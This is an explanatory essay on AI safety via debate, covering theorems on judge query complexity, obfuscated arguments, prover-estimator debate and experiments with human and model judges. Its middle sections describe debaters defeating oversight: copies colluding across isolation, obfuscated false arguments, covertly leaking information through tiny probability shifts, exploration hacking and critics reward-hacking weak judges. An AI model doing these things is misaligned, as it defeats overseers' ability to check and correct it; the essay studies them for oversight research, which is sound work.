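*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work in bits. The debate query complexity of a yes/no problem is the smallest number of bits a judge must read from the question and transcript combined to decide every debate correctly.

The computation is represented as a circuit of simple gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output is wrong. With *s* gates, the judge reads log₂ *s* bits to learn which gate Bob named, one bit for its output and two for its inputs, a total of log₂ *s* + 3. A circuit with a million gates takes about 23 bits, and one with a billion takes about 33.

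The judge can't do much better. If she reads *k* bits, choosing each one based on the bits before it, there are fewer than 2ᵏ places she could look. If the answer can depend on any of *n* input bits, those places must include all *n*, so *k* must be at least about log₂ *n*. Picking places at random and accepting a one-in-three chance of error saves her at most about three bits.

The same idea works when a debate's judge has a long calculation to do. Alice also writes out the judge's calculation, Bob names a wrong gate in it, and the real judge checks that gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the problems a judge can decide by reading on the order of log *n* bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with some fixed extra information for each question length.

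For a question a million bits long, around 20 queries is close to the minimum. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' upper bound depends on the size of the circuit, and has the judge read about 43 bits for a circuit of *n*² gates and 63 for one of *n*³. These numbers are still small, but the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and reading a bit isn't the same as making a human judgement. A person who reads one bit of a contract learns almost nothing about whether a clause is clear. They leave open how many queries a judge would need if the computation consulted people.

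### Whether the assumptions hold

The protocol for varying judgements depends on the copies being isolated. Suppose Alice has stated a probability of 75% but wants the entry to be a 0. If her copy learns that Bob's copy answered 0.6, it can answer 0.3. The sum of 0.9 is above 0.75, so the entry is a 0. In the map example, copies that could communicate would choose different colours for whichever neighbours the judge asked about.

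Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest isolating a copy by running the same model without the earlier messages of the debate. This is easy for a model that only answers in text, but harder for agents with tools or shared files, because the agents could leave messages for one another.

Even a limited link between copies can matter. One-round proofs with two competing teams of two provers can decide only problems in PSPACE when teammates may use non-signalling strategies, like the coin-tossing system that always passed the linearity test.

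A copy may also recognise the purpose of a question without receiving any messages. In the Turing-machine argument, Bob asks only for a bit at a certain time and place, so there is only one way to ask about each fact. In ordinary language, he might ask a copy whether "delivery" in a contract includes unloading, or who pays for unloading. From either wording, a copy could guess the objection he is preparing and give whichever answer helps Alice more. Isolation still makes the copies' answers to each question independent of the later debate, but those answers may not be consistent with each other. Bob can quote two that conflict, but the judge must recognise the conflict, which takes more skill than comparing two bits.

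The theorems also require definite answers. A bit of a machine's state is either 0 or 1, but honest copies may disagree about whether a clause is unclear. The protocol for varying judgements deals with this by making the debate about a probability, which has a definite value even when individual raters disagree.

But a correct prediction of what people would say can still lead to a wrong answer. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. If nearly every rater would overlook one in clause 5, Alice can mark the clause as clear, and Bob can't win by objecting. In a later post on systematic human error, Irving explains that the theory assumes the full computation would give a safe answer if someone could run it with real human judgements. He writes that both the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have identified systematic human error as a weak point of debate. Brown-Cohen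 and colleagues leave open whether debate can still work if the oracle is wrong about some questions.

The third assumption is that someone can write the reasoning as steps that people could check. An AI system might reach an answer quickly but never be able to write out such a version, because the translation could take too many steps. There is a general argument that translation is always possible: human judgement and an AI system's reasoning are both computations, and any reasonable computer can simulate any other with only a polynomial slowdown. But a polynomial slowdown can still be impractically large. If translating a question of *n* symbols takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps, a question of ten symbols needs 10¹⁰⁰ steps.

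The guarantees also depend on assumptions about the debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and acknowledge that this may overestimate them. *How to Avoid Debate* questions the assumptions that the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful. It replaces debate with proofs by a single model, a method designed to work even when the computation consults human judgement.

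If no checkable record exists, debaters must break an argument into parts that the AI system can evaluate but people can't. A dishonest debater may then need only polynomial time to build an obfuscated argument that an honest debater would need exponential time to refute. Prover-estimator debate is a newer protocol designed to avoid such arguments. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists as an open problem whether researchers can add cross-examination to it.

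## False arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Cross-examination helps Bob, the honest debater, only if he knows which of Alice's steps is false. In an obfuscated argument, neither of them knows, even though Bob can be certain that Alice's conclusion is wrong and therefore that at least one of her steps is wrong.

For example, let *N* be the product of two different primes, each hundreds of digits long. A computer can quickly show that *N* isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice claims that *N* is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of *N* into 100 ranges that both debaters think are equally likely to contain a factor, and claims that none of them does. Her conclusion follows from these 100 claims, because a number with no factor up to its square root is prime, but exactly one of the claims is false.

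Bob has to pick one range to dispute, and his chance of picking the one with the error is 1%. Suppose the judge can settle any single range. If they hold ten debates and Bob picks a different range each time, his chance rises to 10%, and he needs 90 debates to have a 90% chance. By then the judge has checked most of the argument herself, which debate was meant to make unnecessary. In reality she couldn't search even one of these ranges. Alice would have to split it into 100 smaller ones, and Bob's chance of finding the error would fall to one in 10,000.

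Bob can still say that each claim has a 99% chance of being true. If Alice says 99.99%, a judge who checks one claim at random will find it true 99 times out of 100, which makes Alice's estimate look better. Barnes and Christiano had already dealt with a version of this problem by scoring debaters on the logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer. Under this rule, Alice scores 0.01 more than Bob when the claim is true and 4.6 less when it is false, so Bob leads by an average of 0.036 per debate. However, his lead comes entirely from the roughly one debate in a hundred where the checked claim is false.

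Distrusting long arguments doesn't solve the problem, because a sound argument can look almost the same as an obfuscated one. Suppose Alice gives a correct argument with 100 steps, and a dishonest Bob says there must be a mistake somewhere but he can't tell where. A judge who sides with Alice whenever Bob fails to name a false step will also accept obfuscated arguments, while a judge who sides with Bob will reject sound ones.

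Barnes and Christiano didn't expect the prime-number argument to fool a judge. Bob could explain that errors in Alice's proof about factors are extremely hard to find, while errors in the proof behind his primality test would be much easier to spot. A judge who finds no error in either proof therefore has much more reason to trust Bob's. Barnes and Christiano were more worried about cases where the judge has no such clue.

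### Why cross-examination doesn't expose the flaw

In the iceberg debate, Alice had to change what she meant by "the iceberg" depending on which step Bob attacked. Here she makes 100 precise claims and never needs to change any of them. If Bob asks ten copies of Alice whether the 37th range contains a factor, all ten will say no, and so will Alice later in the debate. She can commit to her answers because she doesn't know where the error is either, so she doesn't need to steer Bob away from any step. Bob can hold her to the false claim, but he can't refute it without finding the factor.

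In the theoretical version of cross-examination, Bob found the wrong step because he had unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic limits on the debaters, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which is roughly NP plus random choices. A debater must therefore be able to write out and check the whole argument, instead of exploring a small part of an enormous one.

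Alice doesn't need a famous hard problem to build an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe that works for any false claim *F*:

1. Pick a claim *A* that has about a 50% chance of being true.
2. Argue that *A* is true, and that if *A* is true then *F* is true.
3. Call either of these two claims *X*. To defend it, pick a new claim *B* that has about a 50% chance of being true. Argue that if *B* is true then *X* is true, and that if this implication holds then *X* is true.
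4. Defend each of the resulting claims in the same way as *X*, with a new claim in place of *B* each time.

In formal logic, "if *A* then *F*" is false only when *A* is true and *F* is false. Since *F* is false, exactly one of the claims in step 2 is false. It is the first if *A* is false, and the second if *A* is true. When Alice splits a true *X*, both claims defending it are true. When she splits a false *X*, exactly one of them is false, the first if *B* is true and the second if *B* is false. So the argument still contains exactly one false claim after every split. After seven rounds, Alice has 128 claims, and the false one is equally likely to be any of them. In ordinary language, she would look for relevant subclaims that an honest debater might plausibly make and that would help her case if the judge wrongly accepted them.

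### What happened with human debaters

Barnes and Christiano reported that they could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. Their published examples concern an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The only obvious way to find the mistake was to check every step.

Honest arguments were long too. Barnes and Christiano published two that had about 30 steps each, even with less than half of each argument written out. Where the debaters disagreed, the widest gap between their probabilities was about 96% versus 100%. To rule for the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable to expect.

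The honest debaters' knowledge of physics often didn't help them. An experienced physicist may recognise the right answer after solving many similar problems, but a layperson needs a long chain of small steps. If the dishonest side builds the chain, it may look nothing like the physicist's own reasoning. A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the argument was suspicious. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next move, but replied that the expert might only feel that the approach was messy, which would be hard to defend to a judge.

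These results come from a small team that built the arguments itself. Barnes acknowledged that the team hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. The trick was less clearly useful in free-form debates, where dishonest debaters could be evasive or misinterpret their opponents.

### Prover-estimator debate

If nobody can find the flaw, one solution is to stop requiring Bob to find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give Alice the role of prover and Bob the role of estimator:

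1. Alice answers a yes/no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice may receive a small reward, with a probability equal to the one Bob gave her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The system uses Bob's probabilities to decide at random which subclaims count as true, and works out whether the original claim would then be true. Alice gains or loses in proportion to how far this result is from Bob's earlier estimate, depending on whether she predicted the direction correctly. Bob receives the opposite.
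5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with Bob's estimate for it.
6. Once they reach a claim that the judge can decide, her verdict replaces the random result.

In the last step, a copy of Alice that hasn't seen any of the debate gives the judge the evidence, so Alice can't tailor it to the dispute.

Step 4 is a consistency check on Bob. Suppose he gives a claim a 90% chance of being true, and Alice splits it into three subclaims that must all be true. If he treats these as independent and gives each 70%, he implies that the original claim has a 34% chance. Alice gains 0.56 on average if she said that 90% was too high, and loses the same amount if she said it was too low. To be consistent, Bob would have to give each subclaim about 96.5%, or lower his estimate of the original claim from the start.

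In the example of Alice's 100 claims about the factors of *N*, Bob gives her conclusion a probability of zero. He says that exactly one of her claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each claim a 99% chance of being true, which is consistent with his zero for the conclusion. Alice has to pick a claim and bet against his 99%. If she bets that it is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, which averages to zero. Betting that it is too high also averages to zero. She could do better only by learning something about where the error is, and that would help expose it.

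Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this in general. They start with uniform estimates and correct them whenever Alice's strategy could distinguish them from the truth. The number of corrections is limited, so Bob can compute the final estimates with modest resources. However, choosing the corrections requires knowing the right answers, so the proof shows only that a good estimator exists. Developers would have to rely on training to find one.

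### Stability

Bob can respond to a sound argument in the same way. Suppose all 100 of Alice's claims are true and she knows it. Bob again says exactly one is false, so he is completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only one percentage point on each claim. Alice earns 0.01 by challenging one of them. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that Bob can't undermine with many small doubts.

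Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with code review. Bob may be unable to find a bug in Alice's code, but he can estimate where bugs are likely and ask for tests. Alice should provide enough tests to show that the code probably works, even if Bob isn't sure any single test proves much.

For example, suppose Alice offers ten tests. If the code is sound only when all ten results are reliable, Bob can reject it by saying that exactly one is unreliable and giving each a 90% chance of being reliable. If all ten are in fact reliable, he is only ten percentage points off on each. If the tests overlap so that any seven reliable results are enough, he must say that at least four are unreliable, which means giving at least one test a 60% chance or less. An honest Alice who knows that test is reliable can then gain at least 0.4 by challenging him.

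The stability requirement makes this precise. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is judged wrongly with probability at most ε, the conclusion is judged wrongly with probability at most ρ × ε. This bound must hold at each step of the debate, for every ε and however the errors are related. The argument that needs all ten tests has a ρ of 10, and the one that needs seven has a ρ of 2.5.

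In another example, eight of twelve studies find that a drug works. Discrediting any two of the eight removes the majority. If Bob picks the two at random, each of the eight has a 25% chance of being discredited, but the majority disappears every time. The claim that most studies support the drug therefore has a ρ of 4.

An earlier preprint on the protocol defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who joined the project found the error. The corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall probability of being wrong.

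### What the theorems guarantee

The corrected theorem covers a debate with *d* rounds of splitting:

- **Completeness:** if Alice knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is ρ-stable, she can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d* + 1), whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** for any strategy of Alice's, Bob has a response that limits her average reward to that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error η.

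If Alice answers 60% of questions correctly, Bob can therefore limit her to about 60% of the reward an honest prover could earn. Training should push her towards correct answers, as long as η is small and Bob's training keeps up with hers. The proof assumes that Bob chooses his strategy after seeing Alice's, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update of Alice.

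The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round to reward honesty. A dishonest Bob may gain from bad estimates early on, but he must eventually give accurate ones or face the judge. An honest Alice can then recover more than she lost earlier.

Stability also determines how many debates training needs to produce a useful signal, which is about ρ^*d*, ignoring constant factors. With ten subclaims per round and three rounds, this is about 1,000 debates for arguments in which every subclaim must be true, but only about 16 if ρ is 2.5. Bob would also need about 1,000 debates if he had to find the flaw by picking subclaims at random.

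The computation Bob may need grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the theorem is useful only if Alice can make a stable argument with very few subclaims per round.

The protocol will reject some correct answers. A long mathematical proof can fail because of one wrong step, so an honest prover may have no stable way to present it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol can't tell sound unstable arguments from false ones. Soundness doesn't depend on stability, so when stability fails, they expect the protocol to lose useful answers but not to reward false ones. They also think it reasonable to distrust an argument that depends very precisely on many uncertain human judgements. The prover needs only one stable argument for each answer. The researchers suggest that debaters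 could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

The guarantee is also about averages. Alice's reward in a single debate doesn't tell the judge whether her answer to that question is right.

### What debate still lacks

In May 2025, UK AISI published a sketch of how developers might use debate in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The system in the sketch does AI research in an offline data centre, and its developers keep training it through debate while it works. They would have to show that training has found good strategies, that those strategies give mostly correct answers, that the error rate stays low while the system is in use, and that the remaining errors can't add up to serious harm. UK AISI concluded that current techniques couldn't support a strong safety case based on debate.

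Better debate rules came first on its list of missing pieces. Researchers still had to confirm that prover-estimator debate avoids obfuscated arguments, and to find out whether efficient algorithms can produce its debaters. They also needed to relax the stability requirement and limit the damage from human judges' systematic mistakes.

Another gap is that Alice could define a word one way in one subclaim and another way in the next. Cross-examination penalises this, but prover-estimator debate does not, because it checks Bob's estimates against each other but not Alice's definitions. In the 2026 version, a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies her final evidence, but she can still change definitions between the subclaims higher up.

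Debate also gives no guarantee if models avoid trying strategies that training would reward. UK AISI calls this exploration hacking. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to learn about. Developers would need evidence that the models hadn't passed up better strategies, and nobody knew how to get it.

The sketch covers only settings where a few errors do little damage. If one error could be catastrophic, developers couldn't rely on correcting it afterwards through further training. UK AISI called for more experiments and asked how far truthful answers would lead to safe actions.

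### Honest debaters with another aim

A debater might answer truthfully and still use the debate for some other purpose. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) drops the assumption in earlier theorems that a debater cares only about winning. Its result does not involve obfuscation. The paper studies the doubly-efficient protocol for varying human judgements, in which Alice states a probability for each entry in a long record and Bob objects if one is wrong.

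Suppose the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, but Alice also wants the judge to learn whether poor maintenance caused the damage. In an ordinary debate, she could choose true evidence that proves the bridge unsafe and also hints at poor maintenance. In the mathematical version, she raises every probability slightly if poor maintenance was the cause and lowers it slightly if it wasn't. Bob can't win by objecting to any one probability, because each change is too small to affect the verdict.

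Holland and colleagues prove that small enough changes shift Alice's chance of winning by no more than about 1.3 percentage points. The information she reveals grows at least in proportion to Δ² × *T*, where Δ is the size of each change and *T* is the number of entries, until the judge has most of the information. In the least sensitive case the protocol allows, Δ can be up to about 0.04 percentage points. Δ² × *T* then reaches 1 after about six million entries, so the proof guarantees only a slow leak. It also assumes that the true probabilities all lie between 1% and 99%.

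One proposal lets Bob challenge the average deviation over the last *W* entries as well as a single entry. Random errors mostly cancel over many entries, but a constant shift doesn't. With a *W* of 10,000, the judge could detect a shift of about 0.007 percentage points, which would cut the rate of the proved leak by a factor of almost 40. But if every entry is a human judgement, the published settings require about 60 million judgements for each of the 10,000 entries. The check targets only this kind of shift, and wouldn't stop Alice from choosing which true evidence to present.

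### Would training find obfuscated arguments?

Obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice. Barnes and Christiano constructed theirs deliberately, and UK AISI's sketch left open whether trained models would produce them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* gives some reason for optimism. Reward hacking means earning high scores without doing the task well, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning with an AI model as judge. When developers trained a single model on maths tasks using the judge's scores, the scores kept rising while accuracy peaked early and then fell. Training with debate reduced this problem. However, these tasks had known answers, and a debater can often find a mistake in a short mathematical solution, so the result is weaker evidence about arguments too long for either debater to search.

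Training could also produce obfuscated arguments without any model intending to deceive. If a debater defends a false answer with 100 steps and its opponent can only guess which one is wrong, the debater wins 99% of the time under ordinary debate rules. Training then reinforces whatever produced those steps. Making such an argument requires only plausible claims whose truth the debater doesn't know, so a model might learn to do it by trial and error.

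In the human experiments, dishonest debaters relied on evasion and ambiguity until the team changed the rules, and obfuscation remained a problem after those changes. Today's models may likewise have easier ways than obfuscation to beat a weak judge. If so, finding few obfuscated arguments now would be weak evidence of what models would do once developers had blocked the easier methods.

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced a protocol that in theory removes the reward for obfuscation. Barnes praised the technical work at the time but said it shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that split questions into parts. Many of the arguments that worried her in 2020 were long chains in which a few errors could ruin the conclusion. An honest prover can benefit from the protocol only by finding a more robust argument for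 the same answer, and nobody has shown how often one exists.

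## How debate and questioning have fared with real judges

The theorems about debate assume that a debater can find the right objection and that the judge will recognise it. Since the physics debates of 2019 and 2020, most experiments have tested these assumptions with much simpler debates, in which two sides exchange a few short speeches and a judge picks a winner. Experimenters need questions whose answers they can check but that the judge can't answer alone, so they often withhold information from the judge. Many use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about short stories. The debaters read the story, and the judge learns about it mainly from them.

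Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser must argue for the wrong answer half the time. Nobody contradicts the adviser, so the comparison shows what an opponent adds.

### Hidden stories

In two studies from 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave judges 90 seconds with a story and one or two rounds of argument from human debaters. The arguments did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) suggest that this was because judges could learn too much by skimming the story and couldn't ask questions, and because debaters rarely had to defend their claims against criticism.

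In their own experiment, Michael and colleagues hid the story completely from the judges. Their debaters were mostly members of a university debating team, and judges could question both sides for as many rounds as they liked. Each speech could include up to 250 characters of verified quotes from the story. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and in 74% of 96 sessions with a single adviser.

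Judges also gave a probability for each answer. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who said 50% and stopped at once would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates but −1.24 with a single adviser, so they would have scored better by ignoring the adviser and saying 50% at once.

The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were then right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with a single adviser. GPT-4 quoted less of the story than people did, often repeated its quotations, and rarely engaged with its opponent's points.

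Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had more success with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their debaters could read the story, but their judges could not. Debate beat a single adviser, and its advantage grew with the debaters' skill. However, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, point out that the model judging the single-adviser sessions agreed with the strongest advisers over 90% of the time. If an adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, a judge that agrees this often can be right at most 60% of the time, so debate was compared with a weak baseline.

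*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see the whole problem. Shah and colleagues report that when no information was hidden from the judge, debate did not significantly outperform asking the weak judge the question directly. This suggests that much of the earlier benefit came from debaters showing the judge parts of a text that the judge couldn't read.

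### Evidence or refutation?

Arnesen and colleagues' experiment comes closest to separating the two. They trained a small Llama model to win debates about QuALITY stories before a judge based on GPT-4-Turbo, which saw only the debaters' arguments and quotations. They trained another copy to persuade the same judge as a single adviser. They then compared four ways of presenting the arguments, averaging the results over different stages of training:

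| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adviser's case for one answer | 68% |
| A case for each answer, judged separately, with the verdicts averaged | 72% |
| A case for each answer, side by side, by advisers who hadn't seen each other's arguments | 75% |
| A debate in which each side could reply to the other | 77% |

Debate beat the single adviser by nine percentage points, and still by seven when neither side could reply to the other. The other two points may not come from refutation either, because the debaters and advisers were trained differently. One-round debates, which allowed no replies, also produced verdicts as accurate as those from two-round debates.

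One of the published transcripts suggests why replies helped so little. The debaters disagree about why a fictional family is travelling, and each accuses the other of misinterpreting a character's words. The judge can't read the story to see who is right, and either debater could make the accusation even if it were false.

Training the debaters to win still raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, although nobody told the debaters which answers were correct. By the end of training, they were quoting almost twice as much of the story. Training also made the adviser more persuasive, but it didn't make the judge more accurate. By the last stage, 98% of what the adviser quoted in its second speech repeated quotations from its first.

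### Judges who start with the wrong idea

The QuALITY judges knew nothing about the stories, whereas an overseer may have strong opinions about a real question. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes an experiment in which human judges with different beliefs about COVID-19 assessed claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. Language models instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs judged with 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

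In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half began with a false belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably think that American policy on them in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research, when it restricted an existing market. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true claim and another argued for the false one.

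Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, a statistically significant change. In a separate group who consulted a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not significant. The rise is weaker evidence for debate than it seems, because the debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give. If some judges had switched answers at random, accuracy would also have risen towards 50%. The groups were also small, since the percentages imply about 92 and 80 people, so chance could explain the nine-point difference between their final scores.

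Carro and colleagues also tested whether a corrected belief carried over to related questions. Some judges read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about another claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% before the debate, a difference too small to rule out chance. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when groups voted after reading the debate, with more weight given to confident members. Discussing the debate with one another did not improve the groups' accuracy further.

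### Models as judges

When Carro and colleagues used models as judges without assigning them prior beliefs, the results varied widely. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though this could have been chance. Accuracy for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. The larger models could already answer most of the questions, so they were poor stand-ins for an overseer who can't.

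In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for what separates the successes from the failures. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or grid puzzle and argued for it. A second copy of the model, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, then judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition had no critic.

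Elasky and colleagues scored the judges from 0 to 100, giving equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions so that a judge couldn't do well by approving everything. They also read samples of the correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself:

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
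|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairs, the critic gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program would fail. These judges approved fewer wrong solutions, and they didn't reject noticeably more of the right ones. In the other two pairs, the judge often summarised the critic's objection as an opinion and didn't test it.

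However, the critics in those two pairs were also no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so more careful checking might not have helped. Five pairs are too few to separate the two explanations. The gain also depended on the instructions, falling from 14 points to 7.3 for the larger Qwen pair when the prompt was simpler.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later replies in 94% to 99% of cases. This agrees with Arnesen and colleagues' finding that replies add little. But the opening speeches in their study couldn't respond to anything, while the critic's first message here responded to the proposed solution and so could expose a contradiction between the solution and the problem.

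Replies may matter more in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a mathematics experiment in which Google DeepMind researchers trained one model both to write solutions and to criticise them for a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. With an even weaker judge, the solver learned to exploit the judge sooner, but letting it reply to the critic compensated for this.

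The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long answers. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms grew much longer and it won almost every debate, presumably including many about correct solutions. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance but also prevented the critic from explaining complicated errors fully. The researchers think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

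### How judges overlook a contradiction

A judge can fail to notice a contradiction even after a debater has pointed it out. Michael and colleagues examined the roughly 24 debates that their human judges decided wrongly and identified one or more causes for each. In 38% of them, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. In 25%, the judge stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other's opening speech. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring judges to wait at least one more round.

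In 46% of the wrongly decided debates, however, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence to the judge, and in 21% they hadn't responded to the opponent. Better debaters should make fewer of these mistakes, though better dishonest debaters should also be harder to refute.

A judge may also notice a false statement and decide that it doesn't matter. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to punish any statement that an opponent reveals as misleading. Michael and colleagues instead told their judges to work out which answer was correct, because even honest people make mistakes. Judges still usually ruled against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie. But in 8% of the wrongly decided debates, the honest debater had said something false and was caught, so a stricter rule could have made those verdicts worse. None of the error categories covers judges who noticed a contradiction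 but dismissed it as minor, so nobody knows how often this happened.

### Style

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges respond to style when the evidence stays the same. The study used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers had most often blamed. Each side gave an account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal.

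They then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit a weakness in human judgement:

- **Anchoring:** the debater relies on the judge's tendency to give too much weight to early information.
- **Fallacies:** the debater uses faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- **Jargon:** the debater uses technical or legal language that adds nothing of substance.
- **Verbosity:** the debater speaks at greater length and adds another supporting reason.

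Two versions for each style and side, plus one unaltered debate per story, made 68 debates. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit, and those who were right received a small bonus.

Judges sided with the first speaker 67% of the time when that speaker used one of these styles, and 50% of the time when the second speaker did. Liu and colleagues report half of this gap, 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), as the average shift towards the side using the style. Estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant by itself.

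The experiment shows that style can sway judges, but it is a weak test of whether an opponent can stop this. Liu and colleagues kept the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent replied to the original argument and couldn't point out the added fallacies or jargon. They also kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six language models towards the side using the style and moved none away, so the average effect of such styles may be smaller than the experiment suggests. The debaters were told to use the styles, so the results don't show whether models would learn them in training.

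Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. But the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so one pair of stories may have been harder.

Only 30% of the judges who read an altered debate could say which side Liu and colleagues had altered. These judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. Recognising the alteration may have protected them from its influence. However, judges answered the questions about bias after giving their verdict, so they may have been readier to see bias in a side they had already rejected. Among judges who explained their decisions, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. A checklist that directs judges to such evidence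 might help, but nobody has tested one in this setting.

### Has anyone tested cross-examination?

No published experiment seems to have tested cross-examination in full, where a debater questions a saved copy of its opponent that lacks the later context and can quote the answer to a judge, although a limited search could have missed one. Barnes and colleagues tried human substitutes for this in a few example debates but didn't measure their effect. Other experiments test parts of the idea.

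Questions from the judge are the most obvious substitute for cross-examination. Michael and colleagues found that careful questions sometimes got a dishonest adviser to reveal the truth, but in 52% of the wrongly decided sessions with a single adviser, the judge hadn't obtained the key evidence. In preliminary runs, Elasky and colleagues let a model judge ask questions and found no significant effect on accuracy. In either case, whoever answers has seen the whole conversation so far and can choose whichever meaning is now most convenient. The judge must also think of the questions, which the opponent does in cross-examination.

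Verified quotations test whether a judge can recognise a conflict between a debater's claim and a source the debater can't alter, but they don't establish what the debater meant by an earlier statement. Irving and colleagues tried something similar in an informal game. Two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was before a judge who couldn't see it. Each could reveal one pixel to the judge. In their example, the honest player points to the cat's green eye, and the liar says it is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would continue above or below that spot, and they argue until a single pixel can settle the matter. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they reported no formal results.

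Rebuttals let an opponent point out contradictions in a debater's earlier statements. The debater can still reinterpret its words, except in a final round when it can't reply. Verdicts barely changed when experimenters removed the replies, so these experiments give little reason to think that judges relied on contradictions between speeches.

Irving and colleagues' digit game is still the best evidence that holding a debater to one position helps. The honest program won more often when the liar had to choose a false digit in advance. Most later experiments also fix each side's answer from the start, so they can't show how much this helps. Carro and colleagues also told their debaters to follow one coherent line of reasoning, partly to stop them from exploiting ambiguous language. But they ran no debates without this instruction, and a debater might disobey it to win.

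A direct test would be fairly simple with language models. Using the same debates, experimenters could cross-examine either a copy that has read the whole debate or one that has read only up to the disputed statement. Any difference in the judge's accuracy would show the effect of hiding the later context.

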